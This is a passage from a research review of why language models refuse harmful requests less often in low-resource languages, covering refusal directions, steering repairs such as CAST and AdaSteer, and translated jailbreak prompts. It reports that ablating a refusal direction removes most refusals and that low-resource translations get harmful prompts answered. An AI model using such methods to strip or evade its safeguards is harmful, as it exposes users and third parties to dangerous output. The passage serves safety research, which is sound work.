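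Ivanova doesn't report how many prompts passed the filter or which tokens were on the lists. A useful control would be to recompute the English direction from only 20 or 30 refused prompts. If it then transferred as badly as the Tajik one, the shortage of examples would be enough to explain the Tajik result, without supposing that the model represents refusal differently in Tajik. Results from Aziz and colleagues make this explanation plausible. They used directions to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and found that directions learned from a low-resource language improved with more examples. With few examples, these directions usually did worse than a direction from high-resource languages with an adjusted threshold.

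### One model and partly checked translations

All of Ivanova's results come from one Qwen model. Wang and colleagues provide some support from other models, in which the Yoruba direction transferred poorly. Three added languages are also too few to separate the effect of rare refusals from those of scarce training data, script or translation quality.

Ivanova translated the prompts with Google's paid translation service and reviewed them using fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Persian. This review works better for Belarusian and Tajik, which are close to Russian and Persian respectively, than for Bashkir, where Ivanova relied largely on Russian loanwords and so has the least confidence in the translations. Bashkir also has the weakest direction and the strangest results. In two of the paper's three sample prompts, an English command becomes a verbal noun in Bashkir (roughly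 "the creation of" something), which a model might not treat as a request.

It is also uncertain how well Qwen understands these languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies that a judge had rated as not harmful. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70.1% of these replies were refusals in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where failed answers were more common. WildGuard labels refusals directly, which should reduce the risk of counting failed answers as refusals, but a garbled, machine-translated Bashkir reply is hard for any classifier to label.

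## Harm recognised but not refused in low-resource languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Tajik or Yoruba, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. Recognition here means only that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A direction learned from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages where the models rarely refuse, so they concluded that the models had usually recognised the harm when they failed to refuse. This result rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the activations contain no such information. But the study's harmless prompts were easy to tell from the harmful ones, and the direction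 may partly measure refusal itself.

### The drop in refusals

Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use as training data. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The other seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, are in between. The test prompts come from the extended PolyRefuse.

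Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the unmodified model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

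Refusal of harmless prompts stays fairly low, but it rises about ninefold from the high-resource to the low-resource languages. Selectivity falls from about 87 percentage points to 34. In Amharic, Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there are unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful. Yoruba accounts for some of the rise in harmless refusal, and without it the rate for low-resource languages is 6.5%.

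GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and was told to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals, so a model that "failed to refuse" a prompt may have given a useless reply. When people checked 600 low-resource replies, they agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5%, and most of the disagreements were replies that only GPT-4o-mini counted as refusals. The fall in refusals of harmful prompts is too large to come from the judging, but the refusal rates for harmless prompts are less reliable. With a different judge, Qwen's rates for these prompts were 14 to 18 percentage points higher in Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala.

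### Whether the information is still there

For each model, Aziz and colleagues computed one difference-in-means direction from all ten high-resource languages together, at the final prompt token. They used the layer where removing this direction most reduced refusals of harmful high-resource prompts. After removal at that layer, Qwen refused almost none of these prompts, and Gemma and Llama refused fewer than 15%. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing one computed from English alone, while in Llama the two reduced refusals about equally.

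They then scored low-resource prompts along the pooled direction, which they had computed without any low-resource prompts. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including those in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. It should have been about 0.5 if the models had no information about harm in these languages, or held it in an unrelated form.

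Wang and colleagues had explained failures outside English by poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two findings are compatible, because the silhouette score depends on distances between whole activations, while this AUC depends only on their positions along one direction. But if a single direction is still enough to sort most prompts correctly, poor separation is not enough to explain why a model refuses so few of the harmful ones.

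### How the order can survive when the threshold fails

In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, although the order of the scores mostly stayed the same.

In the two-dimensional example from the background, the harmful English prompts had a mean score of 4.8 and the harmless ones −0.2, so the midpoint, 2.3, worked as a threshold. Suppose that in another language the means are 1.8 and −2.2, and that in both languages each group's scores are spread evenly within 1 point of its mean.

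| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmful prompts above 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.2 to 0.8 | 3.8 to 5.8 | 1 | 100% |
| Other language | −3.2 to −1.2 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 1 | 25% |

Every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, but the English threshold misses three quarters of the harmful prompts in the other language. Moving the threshold to −0.2, the new midpoint, fixes this without any new information about harm. A model's decision to refuse is more complicated than a threshold on one score, but a downward shift would have a similar effect if the model's later layers respond to the absolute size of the score.

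In that case, adding enough of the direction should restore refusals. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing multiples of it, refusal of harmful prompts rose in the low-resource languages, though some prompts still went unrefused. Refusal peaked at a larger multiple in these languages than in the high-resource ones. The weak effect that Wang and colleagues saw when they added the English direction in Yoruba may therefore be partly due to adding too little of it.

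These results cover only harmful prompts. In the example, adding 3 to every score would be enough, because it would restore the harmful prompts to the English range and leave every harmless one below 2.3. Real scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, so the same addition could also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues therefore propose a repair that first classifies each prompt.

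### Directions learned from a few low-resource examples

Instead of moving the threshold, one can learn a new direction in the target language. Aziz and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same small sets of target-language examples. In one condition, the examples only set a threshold on the pooled direction, while in the other they determined both the direction and the threshold. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

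Thresholds carried over from the high-resource languages often worked badly, especially in Qwen and Llama, but one or two examples per class were often enough to improve them. The target-language directions usually did worse with so few examples. This is unsurprising because a direction in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 values to estimate, while a threshold is a single value.

Examples from one low-resource language could also help with another. In Gemma, a classifier trained with added examples from one language had an average F1 of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the other five. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 in Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 in Llama. Much the same correction seems to work across the languages in Gemma, but not in Llama.

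### The repair step by step

The repair by Aziz and colleagues first detects whether a prompt is harmful and then changes the model's activations, without modifying its weights.

For the first stage, they compute a separate harmful-minus-harmless direction in each of the ten high-resource languages and find ten perpendicular axes that span all of them. A prompt's activation then reduces to ten coordinates z₁ to z₁₀, which is why they call the classifier rank-10. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a yes-or-no classifier, gives each coordinate a weight:

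g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀ + c

The classifier flags a prompt as harmful if g is above a threshold τ. Using ten axes instead of one raised the average F1 in the low-resource languages only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.810.

In the full version, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language help calibrate the classifier. According to the paper's main text, the threshold τ is set using only these examples, but the pseudocode adds them to the high-resource examples and fits both the weights and τ to the combined set. There appear to be about 4,000 high-resource examples, so adding 64 would hardly change a threshold fitted to the combined set. The 64 examples greatly improve the results in Llama, which suggests that the main text describes the method actually used.

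In the second stage, if g is above τ, the repair adds λv to the activation, where v is the pooled direction. Otherwise, it removes v from the activation.

The strength λ is the upper quartile of the harmful high-resource scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones. In the example, these quartiles are 5.3 and −0.7, so λ is 6. Adding λ would raise the average harmful prompt's score in the other language from 1.8 to 7.8, well into the range that leads to refusal in English. If the classifier wrongly judges that prompt harmless, removing the direction lowers its score from 1.8 to 0, which makes refusal less likely than without steering.

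### CAST and AdaSteer

Aziz and colleagues compared the repair with two earlier methods that also adapt steering to the prompt. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, CAST. It adds a refusal vector only if the similarity between the prompt's activation and a separate condition vector passes a threshold.

The switch worked well on Lee and colleagues' prompts. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts, but only from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Researchers still use CAST as a comparison method, for instance in *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such interventions.

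AdaSteer, by Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. It adds two vectors:

h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

The first vector pushes towards refusal and is computed from the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The second counteracts the first on harmless prompts and is computed from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts that the model answered. Each λ is a linear function of the prompt's position along the corresponding difference. A jailbreak that lies far from refusal therefore gets a strong push towards it, and a prompt that looks harmless gets a strong push away from it.

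Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested AdaSteer on the same three models as Aziz and colleagues. It raised the rate of successful defence against multilingual jailbreak prompts from 14% to 90% in Qwen, from 1% to 86% in Gemma and from 67% to 100% in Llama. The models still answered more than 90% of the harmless questions in two English collections.

### How well the repair works

This table gives selectivity in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. "Own data" means the training data that came with each earlier method, and "32 examples" means high-resource PolyRefuse data plus 32 target-language examples per class.

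| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Repair, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Repair, 32 examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, own data | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 | 30.9 |
| CAST, 32 examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, own data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, 32 examples | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

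With 32 examples per class, the repair raised mean selectivity from 34.0 in the unmodified models to 54.5. Neither earlier method raised the mean, which was 33.6 with CAST and 6.8 with AdaSteer. The repair closed about two fifths of the gap to the selectivity of 87 in high-resource languages, though it closed about three fifths in Gemma and only a quarter in Llama.

CAST failed differently in Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, refusal of harmful prompts stayed at about 29%, so the steering condition was rarely triggered or the steering was too weak. In Llama, CAST raised refusal of harmful prompts from 32.5% to 52.5%, but refusal of harmless prompts also rose, from 5.9% to 30.0%.

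AdaSteer's figure of 6.8 comes partly from refitting it on PolyRefuse, since with its own data it reached 29.4. Even then, it refused too many harmless prompts. In Amharic, Qwen refused 81.6% of harmless prompts and 71.9% of harmful ones. The original AdaSteer results could not have revealed this because the harmful prompts were in several languages but the harmless ones were in English.

The repair raised mean refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, but it also raised mean refusal of harmless prompts from 9.9% to 12.7%. The increase for harmless prompts was concentrated in Qwen, where refusal rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 39.8% to 48.6% in Yoruba.

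Without target-language examples, the repair still helped Qwen and Gemma but lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. Llama refused fewer harmful prompts in all six languages, with the rate in Khmer falling from 44.8% to 25.3%. The high-resource threshold may have been too high for Llama's scores, which would explain the drop because the repair removes the direction from every harmful prompt that the classifier misses. Adding the 32 target-language examples per class raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5, with higher selectivity than the unmodified model in every language.

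Aziz and colleagues also report that the repair preserved general ability, based on nearly unchanged accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. But accuracy before the repair was between 23.0% and 34.5%, and guessing gives 25% on a test with four options. A model already scoring close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so this is weak evidence that the repair does no damage.

### The failures that remain

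The next table shows the percentage of all harmful prompts in low-resource languages that fall under each combination of classifier decision and reply, after the repair with 32 examples per class.

| Model | Flagged, refused | Flagged, not refused | Missed, refused | Missed, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 26.2 | 6.3 | 25.9 |

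In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures are classifier errors. When the classifier flags a prompt and the direction is added, Gemma almost always refuses. In Qwen, 67.8% of the remaining failures are prompts that the classifier flagged but the model still did not refuse. Llama's remaining failures divide about equally between the two kinds.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many of the original failures were on prompts that the classifier flagged. Of all the harmful prompts, Qwen failed to refuse 71.2% before the repair, and the classifier missed 15.4%. Even if Qwen failed on every prompt that the classifier missed, the classifier flagged at least 78% of the prompts that Qwen failed to refuse. The minimum is 68% for Gemma and 52% for Llama.

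For most of the original failures, a simple classifier correctly identified the prompt as harmful from the model's activations. This is the best support for the paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The title fits Gemma well, where acting on the classifier's signal repaired about two thirds of the failures. It fits Llama less well, because the classifier missed almost a third of the harmful prompts even after calibration, and the information about harm may be weak for those prompts. The evidence gives much better support to the abstract's narrower claim that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures.

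Qwen's failures show that the threshold is not the only thing that can go wrong. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but more than half of all the harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. The words of a refusal may be too improbable in Amharic for the added direction to produce them, as Shafran and Geva's results would suggest. Some replies may also be garbled, and the judge counts garbled replies as non-refusals. Or the classifier may be flagging these prompts because of something other than harm.

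### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda argue for the last of these possibilities. They trained two classifiers on English prompts, one on AdvBench and Alpaca, where harmful and harmless prompts differ in style, and one on XSTest, where they are worded similarly. To see how much the difference in style matters, they tested each classifier on translations of the same kinds of prompt. The table gives some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

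| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With the easy prompts, the results match those of Aziz and colleagues. When the harmful and harmless prompts are similar, separation remains strong in high-resource languages but falls sharply in low-resource ones, and is close to chance in Amharic. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, gave similar results. If Qwen can't distinguish harm from alarming wording in Amharic, many of the prompts it flags but doesn't refuse could be failures of recognition after all.

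Poor translation could be an alternative explanation, since many XSTest questions depend on English double meanings, like "killing" the lights, which a translation program may take literally. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese came out about equally well, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, comparing the texts may not reveal a lost double meaning.

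The link with resource level is also uncertain, partly because the analysis covered only nine target languages. Languages whose words break into more tokens tended to lose more separation, and after controlling for this, resource level was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Balani and Panda also did not test the pooled direction itself on XSTest, so their result casts doubt on what that direction measures but is not conclusive.

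*Minionese*, which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, found that harm detection was close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues, as do the geometric results from a study of four African languages.

A threshold can also err in the opposite direction, by blocking harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), classifiers trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data kept most of their ability to rank harmful requests above matched harmless ones on the same topic (0.829 to 0.929). But at their original thresholds, they wrongly blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the matched harmless requests. The 32 harmless examples in the repair come from PolyRefuse, so a threshold that suits them may still block a legitimate question about medicines or computer security.

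Aziz and colleagues also tested prompts from outside PolyRefuse. On IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or checked, the repair raised refusal from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. This shows that the method also works on prompts that aren't machine translations of familiar English ones. But steering every prompt, whether or not the classifier flagged it, gave refusal rates only 2 to 4 points higher, because the classifier flagged about 95% of them. Since IndoSafety has no harmless prompts, these results can't show whether the classifier detected harm or would flag most prompts of this kind, harmful or not.

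### Harmfulness or refusal

The name "harmfulness direction" is also open to doubt, because Aziz and colleagues made two choices that favour a direction representing refusal. They took the direction at the final token, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found that activations group mainly by whether the model is going to refuse. They also chose the layer by how much removing the direction reduced refusals.

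In Amharic, Qwen refuses about 5% of both harmful and harmless prompts, so a score that depended only on the decision to refuse would have an AUC of about 0.5. The actual AUC was well above chance, so the score must also reflect something else, which could be harm, style, or an inclination to refuse that is too weak to change the reply.

All the results would fit a direction that mixes harm and refusal, but they would then mean something different. Suppose again that the final activation has one part for harm and one for refusal, each either 0 or 1. At the average refusal rates for the high-resource languages, the difference in means is about (1, 0.87), so the unit direction is about (0.75, 0.66). A harmful prompt scores 1.41 if the model is about to refuse it and 0.75 if not. A harmless prompt that the model is about to answer scores 0.

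The average harmful score is then about 1.33 in the high-resource languages, where the model refuses 88% of harmful prompts, and 1.04 in the low-resource ones, where it refuses 44%. The order is unchanged and the harmful scores shift downward, as Aziz and colleagues observed, but here the missing refusals cause the shift rather than result from it. The addition experiments don't rule this out, because adding a direction that is partly refusal would restore refusals in either case.

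A better test would measure the score at the last token of the instruction, before the template's markers. If harmful prompts in Amharic or Swahili scored as high there as English ones, and higher than harmless prompts with similar wording, the failure would come after the model recognises harm. The reply-inversion task could then test whether adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm in those languages, as it did for English prompts in Qwen2.

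## Literal and culturally adapted prompts in four African languages

PolyRefuse's low-resource prompts are machine translations of English requests. A model may fail to refuse one because it handles the language poorly, or because the request is unlike anything a speaker of that language would write. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using literal and culturally adapted versions of prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

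In the three models they measured, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had little in common with the English one, whether the harmful prompts were literal or culturally adapted. They conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages. Their results suggest that cultural adaptation makes little difference, but the conclusion about a universal representation is less secure because their harmless prompts came from different sources in different languages. That conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found in Swahili and Amharic.

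### Two versions of each prompt

The dataset, LoDNA, extends Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of prompts that a model should decline. Oppong and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate, and native speakers among the co-authors corrected the grammar and meaning to produce the literal version. The native speakers then rewrote each prompt the way people in their community would put it, following a shared guideline and checking one another's versions.

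Some adaptations are very small. In one Swahili request about a bank account, only the word for "fake" changes. A Hausa example changes more, turning a question about suing a competitor into a statement that the speaker will sue. Judging by these examples, LoDNA tests local wording more than local kinds of harm. The Hausa example also shows that some requests are mild enough that a model might reasonably answer them in any language.

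### The retained component

Oppong and colleagues compared the average activation on harmful prompts with the average on harmless ones, at the final input token of layer 16. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. If r_en is the harmful-minus-harmless difference in English and r_target is the same difference in another language, then:

retained component = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

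The retained component is the average harmful score minus the average harmless score in the target language, divided by the same quantity in English, with all scores measured along the English direction. If the English difference is (3, 4), a target difference of (1.5, 2) points the same way but is half as long, so the retained component is 50%. A target difference of (4, −3) is at right angles to the English one, so the retained component is 0%. A negative value means that harmful prompts in the target language score lower on average than harmless ones.

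The table gives the retained component in per cent for the literal version, followed by the adapted version.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

The retained component exceeds 10% only for Swahili in Llama, and half of the 24 values are negative. This component is the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, and both factors lower it. Dividing the reported components by the reported cosines shows that the target differences were 28% to 61% as long as the English ones, so even a perfectly parallel difference would have a retained component of at most 61%. The angle matters more, because every cosine with English lies between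 −0.15 and 0.15 except for Swahili in Llama, where it is 0.46.

Oppong and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions. Prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic generally formed compact clusters away from the harmful English prompts, which they interpreted as further evidence against a universal representation of harm. This evidence is weak, because a shift that affects every prompt in a language would move its cluster even if the difference between harmful and harmless prompts stayed the same. In Llama, for example, the Swahili activations had negative scores along the English direction, but the harmful-minus-harmless difference in Swahili was well aligned with it.

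### How much cultural adaptation explains

The retained component averages 2.4% for the literal prompts and 1.5% for the adapted ones across the twelve combinations of model and language. It is 100% in English by definition, so nearly all of the drop already appears with the literal translations. Adaptation lowered the value further in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points.

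Oppong and colleagues also compared the literal and adapted differences with each other. The cosine ranged from 0.95 to 0.996, which they interpret as a sign that the two versions are semantically aligned. But they computed both differences by subtracting the same harmless average. If both kinds of harmful prompt lie far from that average for some shared reason, such as style or topic, the cosine will be high whether or not the model represents their harm in the same way.

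For example, suppose the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents style. If the literal prompts differ from the harmless ones by (1, 5) and the adapted prompts differ by (0, 5), adaptation has removed the harm signal, but the cosine between the two differences is still 0.98. The small changes in the retained component therefore support the conclusion that adaptation matters little here better than the cosines do, although those changes are measured only along the English direction.

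More extensive adaptation may have a larger effect. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models generally refused culturally adapted prompts less often than plain translations in Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Adaptation also lowered refusals in English, so the effect doesn't depend on the language being low-resource. The adapted prompts were richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them, so some of the drop may come from changes in the request itself.

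### Refusal probabilities

To connect the activations with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to begin its reply with one of a list of standard refusals, in English or the target language. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. They infer that the models fail to start a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases.

That inference is too strong, since a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. In the paper's example of a safe Swahili reply, Llama begins without an apology, saying it is unable to open bank accounts. The average for literal Swahili prompts is only 0.22%, so Llama's own figure must be below 1%. Yet when Aziz and colleagues had complete replies judged, the same Llama model refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts. The two studies used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

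The refusal probabilities also don't closely follow the geometry. Hausa has some of the lowest retained components but by far the highest refusal probability, at 3.57% for literal prompts and 3.95% for adapted ones. Adaptation lowered its retained component in all three models but slightly raised its average refusal probability. Oppong and colleagues say the two measures agree in Mistral, where refusal probability fell from 1.00% to 0.87% with adaptation. In Llama, it rose from 1.83% to 2.23%.

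### A small gap can still separate the prompts

A low retained component doesn't contradict a high AUC, because the retained component depends only on averages, while AUC also depends on how widely the individual scores vary. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, and their averages are d apart, then:

AUC = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x. The √2 appears because AUC compares two randomly chosen scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

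Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are 10 apart in English but only 0.8 apart in the target language, so the retained component is 8%. If the standard deviation in the target language is 0.3, then d / (s√2) is about 1.89 and the AUC is about 0.97. A randomly chosen harmful prompt would then score above a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time, even though the gap between the averages is 92% smaller than in English.

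This depends on the target-language scores being tightly grouped. With a standard deviation of 2, the same gap gives an AUC of only 0.61. Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread, so their results could fit either value. The reconciliation also becomes less plausible as the retained component approaches zero, because the scores would have to be even closer together.

### What the example cannot explain

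If the distributions are normal and equally wide, a negative retained component means an AUC below 0.5, however small the spread. In Llama, the literal Amharic prompts retained −7.4%, which corresponds to a gap of −0.74 on the same scale. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC would be 0.04, so nearly every harmful prompt would score below nearly every harmless one on the English direction.

Skewed scores could break this rule. If every harmless prompt scored 0 and four harmful prompts scored 1, 1, 1 and −5, the harmful prompts would average −0.5 but the AUC would be 0.75. However, a few extreme prompts are unlikely to explain every negative result.

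Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili and Amharic, giving four cases to compare. Their results are consistent for Swahili in Llama, where Oppong and colleagues found a clearly positive component and Aziz and colleagues found an AUC above chance. For the literal prompts in the other three cases, Oppong and colleagues found negative components, while Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance.

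The negative values for Qwen are close to zero and could be noise, since the paper gives no confidence intervals. Llama's cosine of −0.15 in Amharic is harder to dismiss as noise, because the cosine between two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated differences between prompts could produce larger cosines than random directions do. Comparing different sets of harmless prompts would show how large those cosines can be.

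### Differences between the two studies

The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the conflict.

| | Oppong and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | English | Ten high-resource languages |
| Layer | 16 in all three models | 15 in Qwen, 10 in Llama |
| Harmful prompts | Do-Not-Answer, in literal and adapted versions | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, machine-translated |
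| Harmless prompts | From different sources in different languages | Alpaca, machine-translated into every language |
| Token | Final input token | Final prompt token |

Using English alone is unlikely to be the main reason. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in high-resource languages, so pooling ten of them shouldn't change the direction completely. Balani and Panda's English-trained classifier also worked almost perfectly on translated AdvBench and Alpaca prompts in Swahili and Amharic. This shows that English activations can yield a direction that works in these languages, at least for easy prompts, although the classifier did not use a difference-in-means direction.

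The choice of layer can't explain much in Qwen, where the studies used adjacent layers, 15 and 16. It could matter in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, selected by its effect on refusal. Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that using a fixed layer can be misleading. Oppong and colleagues examined some of their measures across layers 14 to 24, which doesn't include layer 10.

### The harmless prompts

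The choice of harmless prompts is the most serious problem for the retained component. Oppong and colleagues took the English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. These prompts are not translations of one another, so each harmful-minus-harmless difference also includes any other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in that language.

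Suppose again that the first coordinate stands for harm and the second for style. In English, harmful and harmless prompts differ by (3, 4). In the target language they differ by the same amount in harm, but the harmless prompts come from another source and the difference in style is −2.5:

(3 × 3 + 4 × (−2.5)) / (3² + 4²) = −1 / 25 = −4%

The retained component is negative even though the model represents harm exactly as it does in English. The study by Oppong and colleagues may therefore understate what the languages share. PolyRefuse has the opposite problem, because translation can carry the English difference in style into every language. If style and harm were both fully preserved, the retained component would be 100% and style would contribute to the AUC, so the study by Aziz and colleagues may overstate how well the models recognise harm.

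Joad and colleagues, who studied eleven kinds of refusal, acknowledge a similar risk in their appendix, that a difference in means may reflect the topic of the prompts instead of refusal. They had a language model label their prompts by topic and found that every kind of refusal covered many topics. Oppong and colleagues do not report a check like this.

Mismatched prompts can't explain everything, because all three models received the same Swahili prompts and only Llama had a large positive component. The native speakers who read the replies also thought Llama handled safety better in Swahili than in the other African languages. The 27% figure therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models, even if its exact size depends on the harmless prompts.

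### The final token

Both studies measured the last token, but neither states whether the researchers added the chat template before recording activations. Aziz and colleagues mention the template only for generating replies, and Oppong and colleagues don't mention it at all. With a template, the last token is a marker, and activations there group mainly by whether the model will refuse. Without one, the last token is the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues took their harmfulness direction. The English difference that Oppong and colleagues call a refusal direction may be closer to a harmfulness direction.

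If they did use a template, a low retained component could simply reflect a low refusal rate. Aziz and colleagues' results loosely fit this explanation. Llama refused 38.6% of harmful and 0.8% of harmless prompts in Swahili, where its retained component is high, but 9.8% and 7.0% in Amharic, where the component is negative. Qwen's results fit less well, because it refused 22.9% of harmful and 9.0% of harmless prompts in Swahili, yet its retained component there is slightly negative.

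If they didn't use one, the last token might be a question mark in a harmful prompt and a full stop in a harmless one, especially if the harmless prompts come from general text. That would add another difference unrelated to harm, which could vary between languages.

### Geometry without an intervention

The study measures activations but never changes them. It doesn't test whether adding the English difference makes a model refuse in Hausa, or whether removing it stops refusals in English. The abstract nevertheless suggests that models encode harmful concepts without passing them on to their safety mechanisms. In the conclusion, Oppong and colleagues more cautiously call their evidence correlational and recommend activation patching to test the explanation.

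Such a test could give a different result from comparing the angles between directions. When Ivanova removed the English direction from Qwen2.5 14B, most of the model's few refusals in Bashkir disappeared, even though the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. A low cosine between the English direction and another language's direction therefore doesn't show that the English direction has no effect in that language.

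The replies are ambiguous too. The paper's main text presents a Swahili reply from Mistral as clear evidence that the model understood a harmful request and complied anyway, but the comment printed under the same example says Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the adapted one. Other replies were plainly language failures. Qwen answered some Twi prompts in French, and several models produced broken Amharic.

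Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that splitting Amharic words into many tokens probably distorts the activations, and that poor text generation may lower the refusal probabilities. They also note that the localised dataset is small and that models with more than 8 billion parameters may behave differently.

Oppong and colleagues say that a safety-aligned language with moderate resources would have been a useful control, but that none exists for open models of this size. That may be true of African languages, but Arabic or German could serve as the control, since the same Llama model refused nearly all harmful prompts in both languages in the fourteen-language study. They could measure the retained component in either language with harmless prompts from an unrelated source, as they did for the African languages. If it were also below 10%, the low values would reflect the choice of prompts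 more than safety in Hausa or Twi.

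## Using English safety signals to strengthen refusal in other languages

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) used an English direction to steer models in Hausa and Swahili, which Oppong and colleagues had not tried. The paper also tested Yoruba, Igbo, Arabic and Igala. Steering usually increased refusals of harmful prompts, but some steered models refused harmless prompts almost as often. Several of the paper's figures contradict one another. Other researchers have tried to extend safety behavior from English to other languages by amplifying neurons, editing weights or training models on refusals.

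### Clamping a score to a minimum

Faruna computed a difference-in-means direction v from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. Instead of adding a fixed multiple of v, the paper uses a clamp, which raises an activation's score only if it is below a chosen minimum α:

h + max(0, α − h·v)v

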